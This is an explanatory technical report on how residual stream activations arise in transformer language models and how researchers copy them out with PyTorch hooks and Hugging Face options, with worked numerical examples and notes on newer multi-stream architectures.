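# Residual stream activations and how they are extracted from language models

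## How a language model produces activations

A large language model turns text into numbers, processes the numbers in a series of layers, and outputs a score for every piece of text that could come next. Between layers, it holds one long list of numbers for each piece of text in its input. These lists are called residual stream activations. Researchers copy and study them, mostly to learn what information the model has computed by that stage. This practice underlies much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by examining their internals as well as their outputs.

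Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Models such as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, but its smallest version, which has 12 layers, is still the usual teaching example because larger models consist of much the same parts.

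### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with an ID number. The model receives only these numbers. *Next token prediction with GPT* (Hugging Face, 2023) shows that GPT-2 splits the sentence "The dog eats the apples." into six tokens, "The", " dog", " eats", " the", " apples" and ".", with the IDs 464, 3290, 25365, 262, 22514 and 13. The space before a word is part of its token, and "The" and " the" are separate tokens with unrelated IDs. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens. The tokenizer splits less common words into parts. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows "empowers" as "em" plus "powers", so a single word can take up two positions in the sequence.

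The model then uses each ID as a row number in a large table called the embedding matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, every row has 768 numbers, and row 3290 is the embedding of " dog". At this point, the numbers for " dog" are the same in every sentence that contains it. GPT-2 adds a second list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, so that later layers process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differently. Many newer models skip this addition and encode word order inside the attention blocks.

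### Vectors, directions and dot products

A list of numbers like this is a vector, and each number is the vector's coordinate along one dimension. The arithmetic is the same in 768 dimensions as in three, which are possible to picture. The vector (3, 1, 2) is a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is the way an arrow points, whatever its length, and it is convenient to write one as an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0).

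The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the two vectors above, it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. When one of the vectors is a direction of length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it. The vector (−4, 3, 5) is longer than (3, 1, 2), but its dot product with the same direction is −2.4 + 2.4 + 0 = 0 because it is at a right angle to that direction. Adding the direction twice to (3, 1, 2) gives (4.2, 2.6, 2), whose dot product with the direction is 4.6, or 2 more than before.

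The direction in this example mixes the first two coordinates. Directions of interest in a language model may mix hundreds. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* gives a small example using real embeddings of 768 numbers. The code subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and adds the difference to the vector for "his". The token whose vector has the highest dot product with the result is " her". One hand-picked example is little evidence of how regular such directions are in general, but it shows what people mean when they call a difference between two vectors a "gender direction".

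### Inside a layer

A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a simple neural network that works on each position separately. Each block computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, producing three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position it may draw on. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ and puts them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The head then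 adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose that at " eats" the scaled scores for "The", " dog" and " eats" are 1, 3 and 2. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the value from " dog" makes up about two thirds of the mixture. A final matrix maps the mixture back to full width, and the model adds the result to the vector at " eats". A head with these weights could move the information that the subject is singular from " dog" to " eats". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats moving information from one token's vector to another's as the basic action of an attention head.

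The list of scores for " eats" stopped at " eats" because of causal masking. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example sentence, the vector at "The" depends only on "The". At every layer, the vector at " dog" is the same whether the text stops there or goes on to mention apples, so anyone who wants to learn what the dog eats has to copy a vector from a later position.

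The MLP block takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. In the 2017 design, the vector went from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back, and the nonlinear function replaced negative numbers with zero. The block processes each position separately, using the same matrices at every position, though each layer has its own. So if the vector at " apples" holds any information about " dog", an attention head must have moved it there, in this layer or an earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes MLP blocks as often transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge. Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP with a set of MLPs and route each token through a few of them, but these also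 work on one position at a time.

### From the last layer to the next token

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled vector and the token's own vector. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the input "One, two," GPT-2 gives " three" a probability of 39.71%, according to Hugging Face. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. If it always picks the most probable token, GPT-2 continues the input with "three, four, five".

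The model computes logits at every position. In "The dog eats the apples." the logits at " the" rank the candidates for the fifth token, which is " apples" in this text. Training uses the predictions from all positions, while generation uses only the one from the last position.

Picking a token usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. In one example from Cho and colleagues, the word "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one, where four other candidates are nearly as likely. Because temperature is applied only to the logits, it doesn't change any vector the model has already computed. It affects later activations only through the choice of token.

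### Parameters and activations

The numbers in all the tables and matrices mentioned so far are parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million of them, of which 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, are in the embedding matrix. Training sets their values, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes. A downloaded model file contains these values.

Activations are the numbers a model computes from a particular input, including queries, keys, attention weights, the numbers inside the MLP, logits, and the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The model file contains none of them. One forward pass (one run from input tokens to logits) over the six-token example produces one vector at each of the 6 positions after each of the 12 layers, for a total of 72 vectors and 55,296 numbers. Ordinary software reuses the memory that holds these vectors as soon as later steps no longer need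 them, so a researcher who wants them has to run the model and copy them before then. Running the same parameters on the same tokens reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences, so anyone who has both can recreate a lost copy.

The terms for activations vary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, and older work on neural networks usually calls them "hidden states".

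### Reading a prompt and generating text

Because masking makes each position independent of later ones, the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. Generation, or decode, cannot run in parallel in the same way because the input at each step includes the token from the previous step.

During generation, software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache for each layer. The computation for a new token uses nothing else from those positions, and recomputing their vectors would give the same results, so the software runs the layers for the new token alone. A recording made during prefill can therefore capture the vectors of every prompt position, while one made during an ordinary decode step can capture only one vector per layer.

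The cache can be very large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b,$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of heads with their own keys and values, $D$ the length of each key or value, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. A model like Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, needs 320 KiB per token. A context of 128K tokens takes about 40 GiB. Serving software used to free this memory when a request ended, but Li and colleagues describe newer systems that keep it and share it among requests that begin with the same text.

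The KV cache is the one large set of activations that models routinely keep, but it does not contain the residual stream vectors that interpretability researchers want. In Llama-3.1-70B, the key and value for each token at each layer total 2,048 numbers, while the vector they are computed from has 8,192, so no matrix can recover that vector from them.

### Early recordings of hidden states

Researchers recorded the internal states of language-processing networks long before transformers existed. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a small artificial grammar and clustered its hidden activation patterns. The patterns carried information about the whole path through the grammar so far, not just the latest symbol.

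The best-known early study is Elman (1991), *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. Elman used a recurrent network whose 70 hidden units received each new word along with a copy of their own previous state. He trained it to predict the next word in sentences, many with relative clauses, built from about two dozen items. Then he froze the weights, presented test sentences and recorded the hidden units' activations after each word. Researchers still use this procedure, but a transformer produces one vector per position and layer instead of one per word.

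Elman could not plot 70 dimensions and saw no reason why the interesting ones should line up with individual units, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The second direction was important for marking whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart along this direction throughout the relative clause and came together after the main verb, when the number of the subject no longer mattered. Elman showed this by inspecting plots for a handful of sentences, which is good evidence that the information was present but weaker evidence about how the network used it.

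Studies became larger and more systematic with deep learning. According to Barez and colleagues, many groups trained probes between about 2016 and 2019. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. The groups tested whether probes could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a given layer, and found that they could in many cases. However, a successful probe does not establish that the model itself relies on the property.

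The name "residual stream" came into use for transformers in 2021, with a paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Before then, people often called the vectors between layers "embeddings", even deep inside the model. Elhage and colleagues objected that "embedding" suggests a vector about the token at its own position, when the vector often holds information about other tokens too. "Residual" means that each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The 2017 transformer already had such additions around every block, and Elhage and colleagues traced the idea further back, to highway networks and recurrent networks called LSTMs.

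## The residual stream vector at one layer and position

A decoder-only transformer holds one vector at each position of its input and changes that vector only by adding to it. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^0$ for the vector before the first layer, which in GPT-2 is the token's embedding plus the vector for its place in the sequence. All of them have the same number of coordinates, the model's width $d$. Each layer makes two additions:

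$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(N(x_1^{l-1}), \dots, N(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(N(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})\big)$$

$N$ stands for normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size before a block reads it. Each block has its own normalisation. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The root mean square of (1, 1, 1, 3) is $\sqrt{12/4} \approx 1.73$, so before the learned multipliers are applied, the result is about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 1.73). The vector (2, 2, 2, 6) gives the same result.

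The block normalises a copy of the vector, so the stream still holds (1, 1, 1, 3) when the block's output is added to it. Early transformers normalised at the output of each block, but Ferrando and colleagues note that modern ones consistently normalise before the block. With the modern arrangement, only addition changes the stream between the embedding and the final normalisation, so the vector after layer $l$ is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all $2l$ blocks so far.

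### Reading points and shapes

The equations give three natural places to copy the vector within a layer: before the attention block, between the two blocks, and after the MLP block. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, names them `resid_pre`, `resid_mid` and `resid_post` in its *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documentation. The third point of one layer is the first point of the next, so a model with 12 layers has 25 distinct points per position. A few models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so they have no middle point.

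Software usually processes several texts together as a batch and returns the vectors as one array with shape [batch, position, width]. A snapshot is one row of that array. The same forward pass produces many other activations, and comparing their shapes helps distinguish them from the stream. The last column gives the sizes for one six-token text in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads per layer.

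| Activation in one layer | Shape | GPT-2, six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one reading point | [batch, position, width] | 1 × 6 × 768 |
| Queries, keys or values | [batch, position, head, head width] | 1 × 6 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention pattern (the weights) | [batch, head, query position, key position] | 1 × 12 × 6 × 6 |
| What each head adds to the stream | [batch, position, head, width] | 1 × 6 × 12 × 768 |
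| MLP neuron values | [batch, position, MLP width] | 1 × 6 × 3,072 |
| Output of the whole attention or MLP block | [batch, position, width] | 1 × 6 × 768 |

An attention pattern has no width dimension and does not contain the information that moves between positions. MLP neuron values exist only inside the block. The last row is the easiest to confuse with the first, because a block's output and the normalised copy that a block reads both have the same shape as a stream vector, so code that copies the wrong one will run without an error. TransformerLens lists block outputs and normalised copies under "residual stream vectors" along with the three reading points, whereas *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for locating and editing facts in models, reserves the term for activations at some point along the main pathway. This report follows the narrower usage.

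### A worked example of width 4

Suppose a model has width 4 and two layers, and at some position its blocks add the following:

| Step | Adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Layer 1, attention | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |
| Layer 1, MLP | (0, 0, −1, 3) | (1, 1, 1, 3) |
| Layer 2, attention | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 3) |
| Layer 2, MLP | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 3) |

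Subtracting the snapshot after layer 1 from the snapshot after layer 2 gives what layer 2 wrote: (3, 0, 1, 3) − (1, 1, 1, 3) = (2, −1, 0, 0). This difference is the sum of what the layer's two blocks wrote, and separating their contributions also requires the snapshot taken between them.

The second coordinate shows that a later layer can erase content. Layer 1's attention block wrote a 1 there, and layer 2's attention block cancelled it by writing a −1. If that 1 meant "the subject is singular", the information is present in the vector after layer 1 but not after layer 2, when the coordinate is the same as if neither block had written to it.

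A researcher also can't tell from the last vector alone where its contents came from. The 3 in its first coordinate is 1 from the embedding plus 2 from the last MLP, while the 3 in its fourth coordinate is all from layer 1. Infinitely many other sets of writes add up to (3, 0, 1, 3), including an embedding of (3, 0, 1, 3) followed by four blocks that add nothing. To trace the contents to their sources, the researcher needs the separate outputs, or enough snapshots to recover them by subtraction. TransformerLens has a function that splits the stream into the embedding and the output of each block, but only if the researcher has stored all of those activations from the same run. Another function splits it further, into the outputs of individual heads and neurons. According to its documentation, doing this for every neuron takes so much memory that it only works for small models or short inputs.

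The model's logits can be split in the same way, because each logit is a dot product and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Suppose a token's unembedding vector is (1, 0, 0, 1). Its dot product with (3, 0, 1, 3) is 6, of which the embedding contributes 1, the first MLP 3, the second MLP 2 and the attention blocks nothing. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by about 2.18, so each contribution has to be divided by that same number. Normalising each part separately would give wrong answers, so TransformerLens stores the divisor. An attention block that contributes nothing directly may still have written something that a later MLP used.

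### The stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Blocks affect each other only through what they add to it and read from it. Apart from normalisation, each block reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix and writes by multiplying its result by another. Multiplying the writing matrix of an early block by the reading matrix of a later one therefore gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie between. Elhage and colleagues call this product virtual weights. If it is zero, the later block reads none of what the earlier one wrote, even though both use the same vector. In the example above, a head that reads only the fourth coordinate would get nothing directly from layer 1's attention block.

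Separate messages can share the residual stream by using different subspaces. A subspace is everything that can be built from a limited set of directions, as a plane is built from two. An attention head works with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, so it can write to at most that many independent directions of a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to subspaces that have nothing in common. What a block writes stays in the stream until another block cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

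The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that read from and write to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again that might use their output. They also found hints that some components free up space in the stream. Certain MLP neurons write roughly the negative of the direction they read, and certain attention heads attend mostly to their own position and write back a negative version of the information they read there.

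The additive structure follows from the architecture, but the claims about scarce bandwidth and clean-up have weaker support. The paper's detailed analysis covers only models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. The evidence for clean-up comes from inspecting weights, not from removing the neurons or heads thought to do it and measuring the effect. The number of neurons shows that demand for bandwidth could be high, but it doesn't measure how much distinct information they send.

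### Why single coordinates need have no meaning

In the worked example, it was tempting to say that the second coordinate "means" singular. Elhage and colleagues have an argument against expecting this in general. Take a rotation, which is a matrix $R$ that turns all vectors while preserving their lengths and the angles between them, and whose inverse $R^{-1}$ turns them back. Now multiply everything that enters the stream by $R$, including the embeddings, and multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $R^{-1}$. Where a block used to compute $xW$, it now computes

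$$(xR)(R^{-1}W) = xW.$$

So the queries, keys, neuron values and logits are unchanged. The new model gives the same outputs for every input, but its residual stream vectors contain different numbers.

For example, let $R$ rotate the first two coordinates, sending $(a, b)$ to $(0.6a - 0.8b,\ 0.8a + 0.6b)$. The final vector (3, 0, 1, 3) becomes (1.8, 2.4, 1, 3), and the write (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). A block that used to read the first coordinate now reads along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). It gets 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, the same value as before, although the information is now spread across two coordinates instead of one.

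Normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. The learned multipliers act on separate coordinates, but they can be folded into the matrix that comes next, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Subtracting the mean is also a linear step, and it can be built into the matrices that write to the stream.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". MLP neurons do have one, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a function such as replacing negative numbers with zero gives a different result after a rotation. This is a reason to look at single neurons and to be wary of single stream coordinates. There is also no reason to expect coordinate 412 in one model to match coordinate 412 in another, even if the models differ only in their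 random starting values. The argument doesn't rule out that training favours some coordinates, and measurements on real models show that it does favour a few.

### Superposition

Even if the axes are arbitrary, there may be no set of $d$ perpendicular axes with one feature on each, because there may be more than $d$ features. Superposition means storing more features than a vector has dimensions, in directions that overlap.

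Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A block that ignores negative results correctly detects only the first feature. If the first two are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none are. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

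In high dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors is about 0.04 in size in 768 dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096. A vector can therefore hold a great many features with nearly perpendicular directions, as long as only a small share of them are present at once. The dot product of the vector with one feature's direction then gives that feature's value plus a little interference from the others present.

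Elhage and colleagues inferred that the residual stream uses superposition because a model has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. They expected such "bottleneck activations" to be unusually hard to interpret. The width of a vector therefore does not simply limit how many properties one can find in it, and its features do not correspond one-to-one with its coordinates.

### Models with several parallel streams

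Everything so far assumes one stream, and in 2026 several large open-weight models dropped that assumption. Bandwidth is part of the reason. Making the stream wider normally means making every matrix that touches it larger. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, instead keep $n$ streams of width $d$ side by side and leave the blocks at their old size. The state at one position becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update, here with $b$ counting attention and MLP blocks separately:

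$$X_{b+1} = B_b X_b + C_b\, F_b(A_b X_b)$$

$A_b$ holds one weight per stream and combines the streams into a single vector of width $d$, which the block $F_b$ processes. $C_b$ holds one weight per stream for adding the block's output back to the streams. $B_b$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three from $X_b$, so they differ from token to token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary update.

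In *mHC*, also from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the mixing caused trouble in training. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the accumulated mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000, and the training loss jumped. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every entry of $B_b$ to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, plus whatever the block writes. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek-V4 and the models in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) use this design, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version with four streams.

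In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams of width 4,096, "the vector at layer $l$" could refer to at least four things: the whole state, a single stream, the mixture $A_bX_b$ that the next block reads, or the sum of the streams. The whole state has 16,384 numbers and is the only choice that contains everything later blocks can read at that position. The other three have 4,096 numbers each. The sum behaves much like an ordinary residual stream. Mixing leaves it unchanged because the columns of $B_b$ sum to 1 (very nearly, since the software gets there by repeated approximation), and each block adds some multiple of its output to it. However, the next block reads $A_bX_b$ rather than the sum, and $A_b$ may give a stream almost no weight, so a feature can be clear in the sum and nearly absent from the block's input.

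Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how much the choice of stream matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran 512 stretches of web text through the model and recorded the streams at both blocks of all 43 layers. The four streams start out identical, but from the second layer on, their average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) is only 0.404, so one stream is a poor substitute for another. The stream with the largest reading weight also changes with depth. It is one of the same two streams at 32 of the 44 blocks in the first 22 layers, and one of the other two at 36 of the 42 blocks after that. A researcher who always copied the first stream would record a heavily used stream in the early layers and a little-used one later. This change with depth may not occur in all such models, since earlier work that Zhao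 and colleagues cite found one dominant stream throughout in much smaller models.

Subtracting successive snapshots also no longer isolates a block's output, because the difference includes whatever the mixing moved between streams. By the averages that Zhao and colleagues report, a stream takes about 9% of its new mixture from the other three at each block in the first half of the model, and about 2% in the second half. When they switched off the mixing in the second half, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 1.9%, against 41% for the first half. Subtraction may still be inaccurate in later layers, because 2% of a vector with a large norm may be as large as what one block adds. Recording $B_b$ and correcting for it avoids the problem. Researchers who intervene on the activations must also decide which streams to change, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts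 activation patching and the removal of components to this setting.

Other designs keep several streams without mixing them. Tencent's Hy4-preview has four such streams, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the same approach in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the Qwen model, each block adds its output to all four streams, multiplied by one number per stream. Each stream is therefore a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and subtracting its value before a block from its value after gives that block's output times a known factor. The Qwen Team used this to trace what blocks read, and found that one stream preserved early attention outputs across many layers while the other three stayed local. In tests on 25-billion-parameter models, this design averaged 54.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for mHC and 50.9% for a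 single stream.

The Qwen design also undermines the rotation argument. Its blocks read the streams through a gate that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, computed for each token, and no fixed matrix can absorb this gate. Its coordinates may therefore be more meaningful than those of an ordinary stream, although this is a guess from the equations. In mHC, the weights apply to whole streams, so rotating all the streams together still leaves the model unchanged.

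### Models that choose among earlier outputs

A different change removes the running sum. In the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), each block reads a fresh mixture of everything that came before it at the same position:

$$h_b = \sum_{i=0}^{b-1} \alpha_{i \to b}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of block $i$. Each reading block has its own learned vector, and a softmax over the dot products of that vector with the normalised outputs gives the weights $\alpha_{i \to b}$. According to Kimi's announcement, Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses Attention Residuals.

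In the width-4 example, if layer 2's attention block gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the embedding and the two outputs of layer 1, it reads (0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75), where the ordinary stream would hold (1, 1, 1, 3). The MLP block after it has its own weights. It could put nearly all of its weight on layer 1's attention output and read almost exactly (0, 1, 0, 0), even though layer 2's attention block has just written the negative of that vector. No output is permanently erased as long as the separate outputs remain available.

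Such a model has no single vector at layer $l$. The closest counterpart is $h_b$, the mixture that a particular block reads, and a paper that reports one should state which block it belongs to. Subtracting two of these mixtures doesn't give any block's output, but the model has to keep the outputs separate, so a researcher can copy them directly.

Keeping all of them takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team also describes a version that keeps fewer vectors. It sums the outputs within groups of consecutive blocks and chooses only among the groups. About eight groups preserved most of the benefit, and with eight, a block reads a mixture of at most nine vectors: the embedding, the finished groups and the partial sum of its own group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses groups of four layers. Within a group, subtracting two partial sums still recovers what the blocks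 between them wrote, but the sum restarts from zero at each group boundary. In the Kimi Team's sample code, each layer passes this partial sum to the next, where an ordinary transformer would pass the residual stream. Someone who copied it out of habit would get a vector of the expected shape that contains only the last few layers' writes.

The weights $\alpha$ are a new kind of activation to record, but a large weight on an earlier output does not necessarily mean that a block relies on it. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this by intervening on the weights in two models of 0.6 billion parameters. In the model trained with Attention Residuals, one family of sources received a considerable share of the weight but had no detectable influence on the output. The other model was trained with ordinary residual connections, and its $\alpha$ weights came from a wrapper added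 after training, so they followed a fixed schedule and carried no information about what the model had learned.

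## Copying an activation out of a running model

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a model as nested objects called modules. The smallest GPT-2 is one module containing 12 layer modules, and each layer contains an attention module, an MLP module and two normalisation modules. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls right after a chosen module runs, with the module's output as an argument. The model continues with that output unless the hook returns a value, which then replaces it. A hook can copy an activation without returning anything, and one that returns a value by accident changes the computation it was meant to record.

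### One extraction, step by step

This code copies the vector at " eats" after layer 6 of GPT-2:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()
inputs = tokenizer("The dog eats the apples.", return_tensors="pt")

layer, position = 6, 2     # layers count from 1, positions from 0
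saved = {}

def copy_vector(module, args, output):
    stream = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["x"] = stream[0, position].detach().clone().cpu()

handle = model.transformer.h[layer - 1].register_forward_hook(copy_vector)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**inputs)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

Afterwards, `saved["x"]` holds 768 numbers. Most of the code is there to prevent a particular mistake.

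Calling `.eval()` on a model turns off dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. With dropout on, the same sentence gives a different vector on every run. Hugging Face's loading function already turns dropout off, but it may still be on in a model that has just finished training.

**Registering the hook.** `model.transformer.h` is GPT-2's list of layers. Python counts from 0, so layer 6 is `h[5]`. The path differs in other models (Llama's layers are in `model.model.layers`), and PyTorch's `named_modules()` lists every module with its path. Registering the hook attaches the function to the layer, but the function doesn't run until the model does.

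By default, PyTorch records each operation and keeps the intermediate activations needed to compute gradients for training, for as long as any result derived from them still exists. One stored vector can therefore keep many activations from earlier layers in memory. A thousand stored vectors from GPT-2 take up about 3 MB, but the records of the computations behind them can easily fill a GPU. `torch.no_grad()` stops the recording, and `.detach()` separates the stored vector from any record, in case someone later reuses the function with gradients on. TransformerLens suggests the stricter `torch.inference_mode()`. Training a probe directly on vectors made in that mode raises an error, so the user must first copy them outside it.

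If only one position from each text is needed, selecting it inside the hook, before moving anything off the GPU, avoids transferring the rest of the layer's output. In an example from the Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a 7-billion-parameter model processes 16 texts of 4,096 tokens each, and the output of a single layer takes up 1 GB at 4 bytes per number. One position from each text takes up about 260 KB.

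`stream[0, position]` is a view, a reference to part of the larger array, so storing it without `.clone()` can keep the whole 1 GB array in memory when only a few thousand numbers are needed. A view also changes whenever the array does. In the width-4 example, the vector after layer 1 was (1, 1, 1, 3). If the model's code adds each block's output in place, overwriting the old numbers, a stored view of that vector would become (1, 0, 1, 3) after the next attention block and (3, 0, 1, 3) by the end of the run. Snapshots of different layers would then all be identical. Hugging Face's GPT-2 creates a new array for each sum, so code without `.clone()` may work there but fail on another model, or when a second hook edits the stream in place.

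Moving an activation to the CPU with `.cpu()` frees GPU memory for the next run. `.cpu()` copies a vector that is on a GPU but returns the original if it is already on the CPU, so code that has to run on both devices still needs `.clone()`. The program also has to wait for the transfer. The Kempner Institute, whose tool copies whole layer outputs to the CPU inside the hook, recommends allowing about 1.5 times the usual running time.

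A copying hook left on a model keeps storing vectors from every later run, which wastes memory and may overwrite results someone wanted to keep. A forgotten hook that edits activations is worse, because it changes every later experiment in the session. The `finally` line removes the hook even if the run crashes. Without it, fixing the error and rerunning the cell, as people often do in interactive notebooks, would leave two hooks on the same layer.

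This function also keeps only the latest vector, since each forward pass overwrites the same entry of `saved`. During text generation, the hook runs once per step. After the first step, `stream` normally contains only one position, because the KV cache stores what the model needs from earlier ones, so `stream[0, 2]` raises an error. Using `stream[0, -1]` avoids the error, and appending each vector to a list keeps the vectors from every step.

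Raw hooks work on any PyTorch model and add little overhead of their own, but they can copy only a module's inputs and outputs. In GPT-2, the stream between the attention block and the MLP block is the input to the layer's second normalisation module but not the output of any module, so the researcher can copy it with a pre-hook, which PyTorch calls before a module runs. Attention weights are harder to get because fast attention code computes them inside a single operation and never outputs them. To copy them, the researcher has to switch to a slower implementation.

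### The option built into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return residual stream vectors without any hook code:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
x = out.hidden_states[6][0, 2]
```

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, `hidden_states` is a tuple with one array for the embedding output and one for each layer's output. For GPT-2, this gives 13 arrays of shape [batch, position, width]. `hidden_states` doesn't include activations from inside a layer, and it can't be used to edit them.

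This method also can't select particular layers or positions, so it keeps the activations for all of them in memory until the user discards the result. The memory use hardly matters for GPT-2. For Llama-3.1-70B, each token produces 81 vectors of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each, which take up about 1.3 MB, four times as much as the token's KV cache. Ten thousand tokens need about 13 GB.

The option now uses forward hooks. An earlier version of the library temporarily replaced the functions of the modules being recorded each time the model ran. Cyrilvallez (2026), a Hugging Face developer, explained in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* that this was unsafe when two threads ran the model at once. Each thread replaced the other's functions, memory use grew without limit, and the collected outputs were "fully random". Hooks fixed this for ordinary use, but not for models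 compiled with `torch.compile`. The developers did not add the fix to version 4 of the library at the time, so a web demo or server on an old version may still return wrong activations. With the new version, Cyrilvallez measured 33.3 milliseconds per forward pass without capture and 34.1 with it on a small input to Llama-3.1-8B, although the benchmark captured attention weights, not hidden states.

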